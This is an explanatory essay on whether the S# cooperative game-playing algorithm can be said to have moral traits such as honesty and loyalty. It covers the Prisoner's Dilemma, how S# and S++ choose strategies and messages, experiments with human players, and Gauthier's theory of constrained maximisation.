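# Whether cooperative AI agents can have moral traits such as honesty

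## The claim that a cooperative algorithm is moral, and the terms needed to judge it

S# (pronounced "S sharp") is a computer program for games in which two players do well by working together but each can also gain at the other's expense. Jacob Crandall, a computer scientist at Brigham Young University (BYU), developed it with Michael Goodrich and colleagues at other universities. They published it in *Nature Communications* in 2018. The program learns as it plays and exchanges short messages with its partner. In the team's experiments, two copies of S# cooperated more often than two people did.

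Crandall described that result in moral terms in *Let's make a deal*, BYU's news story about the study. He said two honest and loyal humans would have matched the machines, but "about half of the humans lied at some point". He concluded that "this particular algorithm is learning that moral characteristics are good". His reasons were that S# is "programmed to not lie" and "learns to maintain cooperation once it emerges".

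The statement makes three claims: the programmers built in one trait, the program learned another, and both traits are moral. Anyone with the code and the records of play can check the first two. The third depends on what "moral" means, so people who agree on every fact about S# can still disagree about it.

The conclusion also claims slightly more than its grounds support. If the programmers built in the honesty, then S# did not learn that honesty is good; at most it learned this about loyalty. S# adjusts its play to the points it scores, so it can learn only that loyalty scores well. Much of the dispute is about whether that amounts to learning that loyalty is good in the sense that a parent hopes a child will learn.

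"Honest" and "loyal" have narrower meanings in the research than in the news story. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017), the preprint of the 2018 paper, uses "loyal" for not deviating from cooperation once both players have established it, and "honest" for following through on verbal commitments. It describes S# as only "typically" carrying out the plans it proposes. "Lied" similarly refers to not following through. In an interview with the journalist Eileen Guo, Crandall called the human players dishonest because about half of them "chose to not follow through on their proposals" at some point. That figure counts broken proposals and may overstate the lies, because someone who proposes a plan in good faith and then changes their mind has broken their word but, on most accounts, has not lied. Guo's article, *AI Is Better at Compromise Than Humans, Finds New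 Study*, goes further than Crandall and describes the machines as "programmed to value honesty", though a program can match its moves to its announcements without valuing anything.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The best-known game of this kind is the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles with its structure in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the prison sentences. In the version given in Snow (2017), *Computers learn to cooperate better than humans*, two people are charged with the same crime. Each serves one year if both deny it, and two years if they betray each other. If only one betrays the other, the betrayer goes free and the other serves three years.

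A common version, which the S# team also used, replaces the years with points. A player cooperates by doing their part in the outcome that benefits both, and defects by going for the larger share. The first number in each cell is the row player's score.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the two play only once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Two players who follow this reasoning therefore end with 1 point each, although they would have earned 3 each by cooperating.

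Repeating the game changes the totals because a partner can respond to earlier moves. If a partner cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects in every later round, steady cooperation earns 30 points over ten rounds. Defecting from the start earns only 14, with 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine.

This no longer holds if the players know which round is last. Nothing follows the tenth round, so a player could cooperate nine times, defect in the tenth and collect 32 points. The LessWrong page *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the argument for a game of 100 rounds between two players who each know the other to be rational. Both expect defection in round 100, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round 99, and the same argument applies to each earlier round. Many people dispute that conclusion, and it depends on the players knowing when the game ends. S# plays games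 of unknown length. If another round follows each round with probability *p*, cooperating throughout with the unforgiving partner earns 3/(1 − *p*) points on average, while defecting from the start earns 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation does at least as well whenever *p* is one half or more, and at one half the game lasts only two rounds on average.

However, repetition makes cooperation score higher only with a partner who returns good treatment for good and bad for bad. If the partner always cooperates, ten rounds of defection earn 50 points, while ten rounds of cooperation earn 30. Cooperating with a partner who always defects earns nothing.

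A strategy is a rule that specifies what a player does after every possible history of play. "Always defect" and the unforgiving partner's rule are both strategies. A learned strategy is one an agent reaches by adjusting to the payoffs or training signals it receives, rather than one written by a designer. The distinction is blurry for S#, which computes a set of candidate strategies from a description of the game and then learns which to follow.

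In some of the experiments, players could exchange cheap talk before each round, meaning messages that do not bind the sender or change the payoffs in the table. Snow counts 19 prewritten sentences, among them "I accept your last proposal". If the partner cooperates, a player who has promised to cooperate still earns 5 by defecting and 3 by keeping the promise. Keeping a promise is better evidence of honesty when the player could have gained by breaking it.

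### What "moral" can mean

Frankena's *Ethics* (1973), a standard introduction to moral philosophy, distinguishes two senses of "moral". The word expresses approval when its opposite is "immoral", but it only classifies when its opposite is "nonmoral", so a "moral problem" is a problem that belongs to morality. A teaching page from Queensborough Community College illustrates the second sense with a dog that kills a person. The dog's conduct is nonmoral rather than immoral because dogs, as far as anyone knows, do not reflect on what they do.

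Crandall plainly used "moral" as a term of approval. But approval in this sense presupposes the classification, since only something that falls within morality can be morally good. Most sceptics about S# think that it falls outside morality, as a dog does, not that it has done wrong. More evidence of good behaviour will not persuade them, because a dog can behave well too. Crandall applied the word to the program's characteristics and not to the program as a whole, but this does not settle the matter. Honesty in a person is a moral characteristic if anything is, yet we need a further argument to show that whatever resembles honesty in a program is one as well.

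A second distinction, independent of the first, is between the descriptive and normative senses of "morality". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality*, the descriptive sense refers to a code of conduct that some society, group or individual actually accepts, and the normative sense refers to the code that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morality* distinguishes more simply between what people judge to be good or bad and what actually is good or bad.

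Read descriptively, Crandall's claim is that S# behaves in ways that many societies count as moral, which is modest and probably true. The normative reading is a stronger claim, and the two traits fare differently under it. Some societies rank loyalty to the group above avoiding harm to outsiders, and philosophers who put harm first, such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, criticised moralities of that kind. Loyalty is therefore part of many actual moral codes, but its place in the code that people ought to accept is contested. The same problem affects loyalty in the S# sense, sticking to established cooperation, because that definition sets no condition on what the cooperation is for.

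Defining morality by its function would make S# a strong candidate for being moral. The psychologist Joshua Greene defines morality as a set of psychological adaptations that let otherwise selfish individuals gain from cooperating, and Jonathan Haidt's definition also centres on restraining self-interest so that cooperative societies become possible. On these definitions, a program that reliably secures cooperation already does much of what morality does, though Greene's word "psychological" might still exclude it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises two difficulties for definitions by function. First, some actual moralities are dysfunctional and do not serve cooperation, although a defender can reply that a thing may fail to perform its function and still be that kind of thing, as a failing heart is still a heart. Second, many judgments that help people live together are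 not moral ones, for example a rule about which side of the road to drive on.

Philosophers have already had a version of this argument about evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies that score well spread through a population. Some modellers claimed to have explained justice or morality when a fair or cooperative strategy took over. Volkov (2026), in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, reviews Justin D'Arms and Philip Kitcher's criticism that these modellers labelled a strategy moral in advance without specifying what the label meant. If it meant only helping others to one's own detriment, bees would qualify, and presumably bees are not moral. If it meant what humans have, the models left out guilt, resentment of wrongdoers and whatever else sustains human norms. Volkov thinks modellers can answer this by defining morality first, and offers a definition in terms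 of emotions. The criticism applies to S# with little change. "Honest" and "loyal" name patterns of play, and those who use the words need to say what else, if anything, they are attributing to the algorithm.

### Acts, dispositions, traits and virtues

Frankena distinguishes moral judgments that actions are right, wrong or obligatory from moral judgments that persons, motives or character traits are good, bad, admirable or vicious. Handing in a lost wallet is an honest act, but that alone does not make someone an honest person.

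Dispositions and character traits are steps between a single act and the person who performs it. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Even inanimate things have dispositions, as glass does to break when struck. A strategy for a repeated game gives its player a disposition, for instance to cooperate after cooperation and to retaliate after betrayal. A character trait is a disposition that lasts and appears across different situations. A man who tips generously in one restaurant, where he hopes to get the good table, has a disposition to tip there, but it would be odd to call him generous for that alone.

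The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) describes a virtue as an excellent and deeply entrenched disposition that covers what a person notices, values, feels and chooses as well as what she does. On this account, people who deal honestly because honesty is the best policy, or because they fear exposure, are not yet honest people. An honest person treats the fact that an act would be dishonest as itself a reason not to do it. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who held in *Nicomachean Ethics* that a just act is done justly only if the agent knows what he is doing and chooses the act for its own sake. Frankena draws a related contrast between morality and prudence. He notes that both may recommend honesty, but that from the moral point of view, what is right is not decided wholly by the agent's own desires or interests.

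The encyclopedia entry calls it reckless to infer a virtue from a series of similar acts, especially without knowing the agent's reasons. Promises kept over repeated rounds of a laboratory game are such a series. An observer of S# is better placed than usual, though, because its designers know the procedure by which it selects each move. It remains an open question whether anything in that procedure counts as a reason. Virtue also comes in degrees, which should count in the program's favour. Most people who are considered honest have blind spots, and a standard of perfect honesty would disqualify the human players as well as S#.

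### Cooperation and morality in an everyday case

Two warehouse workers, Dana and Lee, share the night shift and agree that, on alternate nights, each will sleep at home for the first hour while the other clocks them both in. Each enjoys the paid hour and dislikes the risk of covering, so each would prefer to take the favour and not return it, which gives the arrangement the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. For a year, neither lets the other down. By the S# study's definitions both are honest and loyal, even though they are cheating their employer. The opening story in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* has the same feature. Its players are two people under arrest for robbing a bank, and if they are guilty, they cooperate by hiding it.

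Then Dana goes to the manager and admits everything. She has defected and broken her word in the game with Lee, but most people would say she did the right thing. Someone who links morality to cooperation can answer that Dana has only changed partners, and now cooperates with her employer and with the colleagues who work their full hours. That may be right, but it still means that treating one's partner in a game well, which is what the S# experiments measured, can be wrong overall.

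Suppose Dana confessed because she wanted Lee's job. Some philosophers would say she acted rightly but deserves no moral credit, while others give her motive less weight than her conduct. The same question applies to S#, which stays loyal because loyalty scores well. Answering it first requires deciding whether S# has motives at all, and whether something without a mind can be a moral agent, a being whose actions can be right or wrong and who can earn credit or blame for them. People also expect an honest person to do more than carry out announced plans; they expect that person to avoid misleading others about everything else. They disagree about how well a disposition must hold up when the partner, payoffs or setting change before it counts as a trait. Crandall's contrast between what he programmed and what the algorithm learned also leaves open whether the origin of a disposition matters,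 since hardly anyone thinks less of an adult's honesty because parents drilled it into them.

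## How S# keeps its word and keeps cooperation going

S# is an older program, S++, with the ability to exchange messages added. When the players cannot exchange messages, the two programs are the same. The difference matters for interpreting the experiments, because some tested S++ and others tested S#. For example, most of the evidence about bullying comes from S++ playing without messages.

Crandall and colleagues required such a program to do well in many kinds of game, cope with partners it knew nothing about, and learn within a few rounds, since people will not play thousands. They did not require loyalty. They did make matching words to actions a design goal, but only for the messages that S# adds.

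### The bargains the program considers

Before the first round, S++ uses a description of the game to compute a set of strategies, which the paper calls experts. Most are fixed rules for playing the whole game, and one is a small learning program. The version that played against people had 13 experts.

Ten of the 13 come from possible bargains between the players. S++ takes a weighted sum of the two players' payoffs, with weight *ω* on its own and 1 − *ω* on its partner's, and looks for the joint play that makes the sum largest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 0, 1, 3 and 5, mutual cooperation gives a sum of 3 at any weight, because both players get 3. If S++ defects on a cooperating partner, the sum is 5*ω*, which is more than 3 when *ω* is above 0.6. Likewise, letting the partner defect on S++ gives the largest sum when *ω* is below 0.4. So a few different weights are enough to find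 a fair bargain and two one-sided ones.

S++ then adds bargains in which the players alternate between two of these outcomes. If they cooperate in one round and S++ exploits the partner in the next, S++ averages 4 points and the partner 1.5. The designers left out longer cycles because a partner would struggle to follow them.

The program keeps five bargains from the resulting list. One is the most equal. Two others each give one player as much as possible while leaving the other at least their maximin value, the most a player can guarantee whatever the other does. In this game that is 1 point, since someone who always defects never gets less, so the 4-and-1.5 bargain qualifies but the 5-and-0 bargain does not. The program picks the last two to be far from the rest, so that the five cover a wide range.

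Each of the five bargains yields two experts. An "expectant follower" keeps playing its side of the bargain no matter what the partner does. A "trigger strategy" plays the same side but punishes a partner who departs from the bargain. The other three experts are a strategy that secures the maximin value, a "preventative" strategy from Crandall's earlier work, and the learning program, MBRL-1, which models how the partner behaves and works out a profitable reply. MBRL-1 quickly learns to defect every time against a partner who always cooperates.

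The menu therefore includes strategies based on unconditional cooperation, fair dealing backed by threats, and exploitation. S++ builds this menu without favouring the fair strategies.

The researchers needed a definition of mutual cooperation that would work across games, so they chose the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of what each player gets above their maximin value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is both players cooperating, as expected. That scores (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4, while taking turns at exploiting each other scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and the 4-and-1.5 bargain scores 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The researchers use this measure to judge play afterwards, and S++ does not aim for it.

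### Why settling for enough produces loyalty

S++ chooses among its experts with two numbers. Each expert has a potential, the highest payoff per round that S++ could expect from following it. S++ itself has an aspiration level, a running figure for the payoff per round that it treats as achievable. At the start of each stretch of *m* rounds it drops every expert whose potential falls short of the aspiration. In the paper's notation, where *ρⱼ* is the potential of expert *eⱼ* and *α* is the aspiration, the experts still in play at round *t* are

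*E*(*t*) = { *eⱼ* : *ρⱼ*(*t*) ≥ *α*(*t*) }.

S++ follows one of these for *m* rounds and then revises its aspiration:

*α*(*t* + *m*) = *λᵐ* *α*(*t*) + (1 − *λᵐ*) *R*.

Here *R* is the average payoff S++ has just earned, and *λ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the aspiration changes. The new aspiration is a weighted average of the old one and *R*, so it moves toward recent earnings.

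The program chooses among the surviving experts by a satisficing rule, which means it stays with one that is good enough instead of continuing to look for the best. *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games* (Chasparis and Arapostathis, 2011) describes the general idea as "win-stay, lose-shift", in which a player repeats an action as long as its rewards exceed the aspiration level and drops it otherwise.

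Suppose, with invented numbers, that S++ starts with an aspiration of 4 and that *λᵐ* is 0.9. S++ considers only experts that could earn 4 or more, so it begins by pressing for a lopsided bargain. If the partner refuses and both end up defecting, S++ earns 1 point a round and its aspiration drops to 3.7, 3.43, 3.19 and then 2.97. The fair bargain's potential of 3 is now above the aspiration, so S++ can try it. If the partner goes along with it, S++ earns 3, which is more than its aspiration, and has no reason to switch.

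It also won't get one while the partner keeps cooperating. The next aspiration is an average of 3 and a number below 3, so it cannot rise above 3, and the same holds after every later stretch. The expert that demands 4 remains eligible because its potential is well above the aspiration. S++ passes it over only because the current expert's payoff is already high enough. This mechanism produces what Crandall and colleagues call loyalty.

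A program that always looked for the highest payoff would have some reason to test whether it could take a payoff of 5 without being punished, even after its partner had cooperated for 20 rounds. Many standard learning algorithms run such tests at random, and to the partner a test looks just like a betrayal. The paper has some direct evidence that the selection rule matters. In a comparison of 25 algorithms, S++ had an average rank of 1.2. EEE, which occasionally explores at random, averaged 9.1 with the same set of experts, and Exp3, which tries to minimise regret over past choices, averaged 17.2. The choice of experts also matters, since S++ averaged 6.1 with a simpler set.

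*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) points out that a learner who eventually commits to one expert may miss a larger payoff elsewhere. But a learner who never commits must sooner or later leave any expert it is following, and an adaptive partner can act so that the expert's long-run payoff appears only if the learner stays longer than that. Neither policy is safe against every partner, so the loyalty of S++ is a gamble that works in the kinds of relationship its designers had in mind.

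This loyalty is also peculiar. S++ uses the partner's payoffs to draw up bargains and work out punishments, but they don't enter into its aspiration level or *R*. The argument for why S++ stays put doesn't depend on the arrangement being fair, and it holds equally well with 4 in place of 3. If the partner gives in to the lopsided bargain, S++ earns 4, its aspiration can never rise above 4 on those earnings, and it goes on exploiting the partner as steadily as it would have cooperated. This wouldn't count as loyalty under the study's definition, which covers only mutual cooperation, but the program has no separate rule for the two cases.

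### What one defection costs

Loyalty alone would make S++ easy to exploit, so its trigger strategies punish a partner that profits by breaking the bargain. The strategy switches to the play that keeps the partner's best possible payoff as low as it can. It continues until the partner has earned less in total since the defection than it would have by keeping to the bargain.

Under the fair bargain in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner who defects once gets 5 points instead of the 3 for cooperating. The trigger strategy then defects, which limits the partner to 1 point a round.

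| | Partner's total | Partner's total without the defection | S++'s total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Round of the defection** | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| **First round of punishment** | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| **Second round of punishment** | 7 | 9 | 2 |

One round of punishment only cancels the partner's gain from defecting, so the strategy punishes again. After two rounds, the partner is 2 points worse off than if it had never defected, and the strategy returns to its offer. Keeping to the bargain is therefore the partner's best policy against a trigger strategy, and a partner that works this out has no reason to defect.

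Punishing a partner lowers S++'s own score more than the partner's. S++ ends the episode with 2 points, when uninterrupted cooperation would have given it 9. S++ loses less, and the punishment is shorter, if the partner cooperates in the first punishment round. The partner then gets 0 points in that round, S++ gets 5, and the rule ends the punishment. Both players finish the two rounds with 5 points, instead of the 6 they would have had by cooperating in both.

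The same rule enforces the unfair bargains. Under the 4-and-1.5 arrangement, S++ defects every other round while the partner is supposed to cooperate and get nothing. If the partner defects in one of those rounds, it gets 1 point. This is a gainful deviation under the bargain, so the strategy punishes it with a round at 1 point. That leaves the partner with 2 points over the two rounds instead of the 3 it would have earned by complying, so it loses a point for refusing to be exploited. The punishment can therefore support fairness or extortion, depending on which bargain the trigger strategy enforces.

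### How the program turns its plans into speech

S# adds two things to S++. It produces messages, and it responds to the partner's.

The messages come from the expert in charge. For each expert, S# builds a finite-state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them, and attaches a message to each move. With a trigger strategy built on a fair bargain, the exchange goes roughly as follows. S# first proposes the bargain and threatens to punish any departure from it. If the partner complies, S# sends praise. If the partner departs from the bargain, S# sends a complaint, and if the partner has also profited, it announces that it will punish them. During the punishment, it sends messages of pleasure at the partner's losses. Afterward, it announces forgiveness and proposes the bargain again.

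None of this depends on the particular game. The machine refers to how well the players are doing, how fair an outcome is, what each should do next, and whether punishment or forgiveness is under way, all of which already exist inside S++. Crandall and colleagues say that S# "essentially voices the stream of consciousness of its internal decision-making mechanisms". "Consciousness" is an overstatement if taken literally, but the phrase does describe the design, in which the same expert supplies both the message and the move.

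S# keeps its promises because it has no step at which it compares a true announcement with a false one and picks the more profitable. People who lie, by contrast, have usually thought about what the other person will believe. S# cannot learn to lie, or learn not to, from playing the game. A programmer would have to add something to make it break its word for gain. Whether honesty that a designer builds in this way counts as honesty is a separate question.

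S# typically carries out its proposals, but not always. One likely reason is that an announcement binds it only while it follows the current expert, and after *m* rounds it may switch to another expert with other plans. In complicated games, its announcements are also vaguer, which makes them easier to keep. The researchers tested a turn-taking game in which two players divide nine blocks and score points for the sets they collect. A plan in this game involves a series of moves, so S# uses phrases such as "Let's cooperate" and leaves the partner to work out the details.

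The study's definition of honesty covers threats as well as promises, so an S# that warns its partner and then punishes them has kept its word.

The second addition is a filter on the choice of experts. When the partner proposes a plan, S# narrows its choice to experts that fit the proposal and meet its aspiration. If there are none, it ignores the proposal and chooses as S++ would. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, S# accepts a proposal of mutual cooperation only once its aspiration is at 3 or below.

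Because S# exchanges messages, a partner can exploit it by repeatedly proposing cooperation and then defecting. So S# responds to proposals less often the more the partner has failed to honour them. It also stops sending messages when the partner repeatedly ignores its proposals. According to the paper, S# goes silent because revealing plans to an uncooperative partner invites exploitation, and because people use the silent treatment to punish and to show displeasure. S# therefore controls what its partner knows by withholding its plans, not by misreporting them.

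### S++ against other programs

Crandall and colleagues compared 25 existing algorithms, including S++, on 144 two-player games in which each player has two moves. These games cover every way two players can rank the four outcomes without ties. They ran matches of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds and ranked the algorithms on six measures, including average score, worst-case score and success in simulated evolution. S++ came first or second on every measure at every match length.

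However, the contest ranked programs by points, and the next two places in the average ranking went to Manipulator and Bully. A generalised version of tit-for-tat, which answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, had an average rank of 15.3, though it does well in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A high rank shows that a program gets good results with many partners, which it can do by bullying them.

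According to the paper, S++ cooperates with partners like itself, exploits weaker ones and limits its losses against the rest. Its example is Chicken, a game in which two players do well if both give way, one does better still by standing firm while the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way. Paired with a copy of itself, S++ first tries to bully and turns to fair bargains only after that fails. Paired with Bully, it learns to submit because it can't do better. Paired with MBRL-2, another learning program, it holds out until its partner accepts the smaller share, then keeps the larger one.

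The aspiration filter causes that last result. An otherwise similar algorithm without the filter, called S, did not learn to bully MBRL-2 consistently. The filter drops every expert with a low potential, which keeps S++ from accepting a fair deal too early, so a partner that adapts quickly gives way first. The two numbers that explain the program's loyalty therefore also explain its opening aggression. In this respect, S++ is close to the philosopher Peter Danielson's "reciprocal cooperator", which cooperates only with those who would not otherwise cooperate with it.

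S++ learns to cooperate with a copy of itself quickly by the standards of the field. In *Learning in Repeated Games*, Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014) ran eight learning algorithms against copies of themselves in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Only S++ reached mutual cooperation within 100 rounds. By then, two others had settled into mutual defection, and the remaining five were still scoring about as well as random play.

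### S++ and S# with people

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also tested S++ on people. Their 58 participants, nearly all graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at one university, played four games of 50 to 57 rounds and earned 5 to 15 dollars depending on their scores. They could not talk to their partners and did not know whether they faced a person or a program. Paired with a human, S++ did about as well overall as another human did. Two copies of S++ did better together than two people, though in Chicken this took a while, sometimes more than 50 rounds, because each copy began by trying to bully the other.

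Crandall and colleagues report that across four games without talk, S++ and a human partner reached the mutually cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds. People paired with each other did not cooperate consistently either, so cooperating about as well as a human did not mean cooperating often. This led the researchers to add messages.

That silent study was the first of three, which together had 220 participants and 472 games. The results that Crandall described to the press came from the last study, in which 66 volunteers played Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Alternator Game with S# or with each other. In some matches, the players could send messages before each round. Crandall and colleagues limited people to the same fixed list of messages that S# used, which makes the comparison fairer but also means they could not explain, apologise or bargain in their own words.

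Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation both between two people and between a person and S#, making it frequent rather than occasional. This seems to be partly because pairs that could talk reached their first run of mutual cooperation sooner. Two copies of S# cooperated more consistently than either kind of pair. Two copies of S++, which is S# without messages, already did as well as people who could talk, and adding messages made that good result more reliable.

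In the same study, the more often players reached mutual cooperation, the more they scored. The correlation was very strong, at 0.909, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers chose games in which cooperation leads to high scores and defined cooperation by a formula that rewards high payoffs for both players. They also say that they value cooperation in these games because it supports high scores, not as a replacement for them. The strong correlation makes it hard to judge the character of S#. If loyalty and self-interest would lead to the same moves nearly all the time, no one can tell from the record of play which of them a player was following.

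The researchers counted how many pairs that had cooperated for two rounds in a row never stopped cooperating afterwards. S# typically kept cooperating, but many people did not, even though they faced the same incentives. The people who broke off cooperation almost always scored fewer points as a result. Much of what the study counts as human disloyalty was therefore bad play, though it may have been disloyal too.

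### The estimate behind the claim about honest humans

Crandall's remark that two honest and loyal people would have matched the machines rests on a calculation. The researchers used the records of the games between people to estimate how often the players would have cooperated if they had all kept their verbal commitments and never abandoned established cooperation. The estimated rate was nearly as high as that of pairs of S#.

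The 2017 preprint says that such pairs "would have performed" nearly as well. The published paper says "could have performed", and adds the condition that everything else the players did stayed the same. That is a big assumption, because people who always had to keep their promises might make fewer of them. Their partners might trust them sooner, which would help, or start to take advantage of them. It is therefore hard to tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

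Still, the estimate suggests that two patterns of play explain almost all of the gap between people and S#, and that S# did not win by calculating further ahead or reading its partners better. That supports Crandall's description as far as behaviour goes, but it doesn't show what produces the behaviour. In S#, the behaviour comes from a satisficing rule and a shared source for words and moves.

S#'s messages reflect less well on it. It sent significantly more threats and what the researchers labelled "hate" messages than people did, and people sent more praise. The participants did not seem to mind. They rated S# about as intelligent as a human partner, its intentions about as clear and its messages about as useful. None of the differences was statistically significant, though with 66 people a modest difference could have gone undetected. But anyone who takes S#'s kept promises as evidence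 of good character must also explain its expressions of pleasure in punishing. One reply is that those messages only label a phase of the strategy, with no pleasure behind them. That is probably right, but then "I accept your last proposal" may also be only a label for another phase.

The interface hid every partner's identity, and many participants could not tell S# from a person. Hiding identities is good research practice because it keeps people's opinions about machines from affecting how they play, but it also means that the results describe how people treat a partner who may well be human. A later experiment with S++ varied what people learned about their partner. In the S# study, the researchers chose to conceal this information, and their choice does not count against the program's honesty as they define it, since S# announced no plan and broke none. Under a broader definition of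 honesty, a partner who lets someone go on believing that they are dealing with a person is open to criticism.

Crandall and colleagues tested S# with people in five games, all with two players who could see every payoff and every past move. They leave games with more players, hidden information or payoffs that change from round to round for future work. Those are the conditions in which people most often find out whether a colleague or friend is loyal, but nothing in the games S# played ever made the established bargain a bad one.

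## The view that morality is cooperation under constraint

According to one tradition in moral philosophy, morality consists of the restraints that self-interested agents would accept if they understood their situation. On this view, we should expect good conduct to be linked to good payoffs, and S#'s loyalty is not ruled out as a moral trait just because S# keeps a bargain when the payoffs are good enough, though many people would say it is. The tradition goes back to Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century, and its most fully argued modern version is David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986).

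Gauthier treats morality as a rational, impartial limit on how far people pursue their own interests. This seems contradictory if rationality means getting as much as possible of what one wants, as economists usually assume. Gauthier makes the problem as hard as he can by assuming agents who are indifferent to one another. He does not think people are really like that, but he wants a morality that would hold even for agents who are.

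### Straightforward and constrained maximisers

A straightforward maximiser does whatever will benefit her most, given what she expects others to do. She makes agreements but breaks them when she would gain by it. A constrained maximiser does her part in a joint plan even when she could gain by not doing it, provided that the plan leaves her better off than if everyone acted independently, its terms are close to fair, and she expects enough cooperation from the others to benefit. If she expects a partner to defect, she defects too.

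Gauthier measures fairness by how much of its possible gain each side gives up. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5, the players can divide their rounds between different outcomes. Neither will accept less than the average of 1 point that mutual defection would bring, so the most either can hope for is an average of about 4.33 points, a gain of 3.33. Mutual cooperation brings each player a gain of only 2, so each gives up 40% of their possible gain. Any other arrangement would make one of them give up more. The Nash bargaining solution, which the S# study used, gives the same outcome here, though the two rules can give different outcomes when the players' prospects are unequal.

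The two kinds of agent behave differently when cheating is safe. Suppose the partner has already cooperated, the two will never meet again, and nobody else will find out. The straightforward maximiser cheats and gets 5 points, while the constrained maximiser cooperates and gets 3. Gauthier locates morality in forgoing the extra 2 points. A shopkeeper who gives honest change because cheating would drive away customers forgoes nothing in the long run, so he is a straightforward maximiser who takes future gains into account.

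### When the constraint pays

If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, the case for constraint would be easy to make. Constrained maximisers would cooperate with each other for 3 points and defect against the rest for 1, while straightforward maximisers would never find a willing partner and would always get 1. If nobody could see anyone's disposition, constrained maximisers could not pick their partners. Gauthier thought that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not perfectly.

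Gauthier worked out how accurately people must judge one another. He scaled the payoffs so that an exploited cooperator gets 0, a successful exploiter gets 1, mutual defectors each get *u′*, and mutual cooperators each get *u″*. A share *r* of the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*. When one of them meets a straightforward maximiser, there is a probability *q* that he recognises what she is, she fails to recognise what he is, and he exploits her.

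A constrained maximiser can count on *u′*. She gains *u″* − *u′* whenever she meets her own kind and they recognise each other, and she loses *u′* whenever someone exploits her. Her expected payoff is therefore

*u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*.

A straightforward maximiser can also count on *u′*, and he gains 1 − *u′* whenever he exploits someone, so he expects

*u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*).

Setting the first above the second and dividing through by *rq*(*u″* − *u′*) gives Gauthier's condition:

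*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/[*r*(*u″* − *u′*)].

The first term on the right is the gain from exploiting someone divided by the gain from cooperating. The second reflects the loss from being exploited, and it shrinks as constrained maximisers become more common. With payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5, *u′* is 0.2 and *u″* is 0.6, so the first term is 0.8/0.4, or 2. If half the population is constrained, the second term is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. Mutual recognition must therefore be more than 2.5 times as likely as exploitation.

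| Share of constrained maximisers | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| **10%** | 6.5 |
| **25%** | 3.5 |
| **50%** | 2.5 |
| **90%** | 2.06 |

Suppose that half the population is constrained and *p* is 0.8. If *q* is 0.2, the ratio of *p* to *q* is 4, and constrained maximisers average 1.7 points on the original scale against 1.4 for the others. If *q* rises to 0.4, the ratio falls to 2 and constrained maximisers do worse, averaging 1.6 points against 1.8. Here, a modest improvement in the cheats' ability to pass as honest makes honesty the less rewarding policy.

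The table also shows that constraint is hard to establish. As the share of constrained maximisers falls towards zero, the threshold rises without limit, and the first one has nobody to cooperate with and many people who could exploit her. A small group can escape this problem if its members deal mainly with each other, because the threshold depends on the share among the people one actually meets. But the condition is a better explanation of how constraint could last than of how it began.

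A deeper objection, from *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994), is that the calculation holds everyone else's disposition fixed, so it covers only a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. When two rational actors meet and both are choosing their dispositions, both become constrained maximisers only on very demanding assumptions. This is a serious problem for a theory about human society but a smaller one for programs, since many of them are simple rule-followers, although S# is not.

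### Faking the disposition, and acting on it

A reputation for constraint attracts partners, so an agent would seem to do best with the reputation and without the constraint. Gauthier answers that people are not good enough at pretending, and that constrained maximisers have every reason to get better at spotting pretenders. That may well be true among people who know each other, but it makes the reason for restraint depend on how discerning the other person is. For example, a dealer's experienced customers might usually be able to tell a crook, so that his *p* is 0.8 and his *q* is 0.2. His confused elderly customers often cannot, and with them *p* is still 0.8 but *q* is 0.5. *p*/*q* is then 1.6, which is below any threshold this game allows. The dealer does best with a mixed disposition, honest towards the first group and dishonest towards the second. Nothing in the calculation counts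 against this, although most people would think it worse to cheat the confused customers than the experienced ones.

A disposition can also be rational to have even when acting on it would be irrational. Suppose a shopkeeper makes himself disposed to burn down his own shop if a gang ever demands protection money. Gangs hear about it and stay away, so the disposition benefits him. But if a gang came anyway, burning the shop would be senseless, however good his reasons for acquiring the disposition. *Morals by Agreement* relies on the inference that if a disposition is rational to have, acting on it is rational too.

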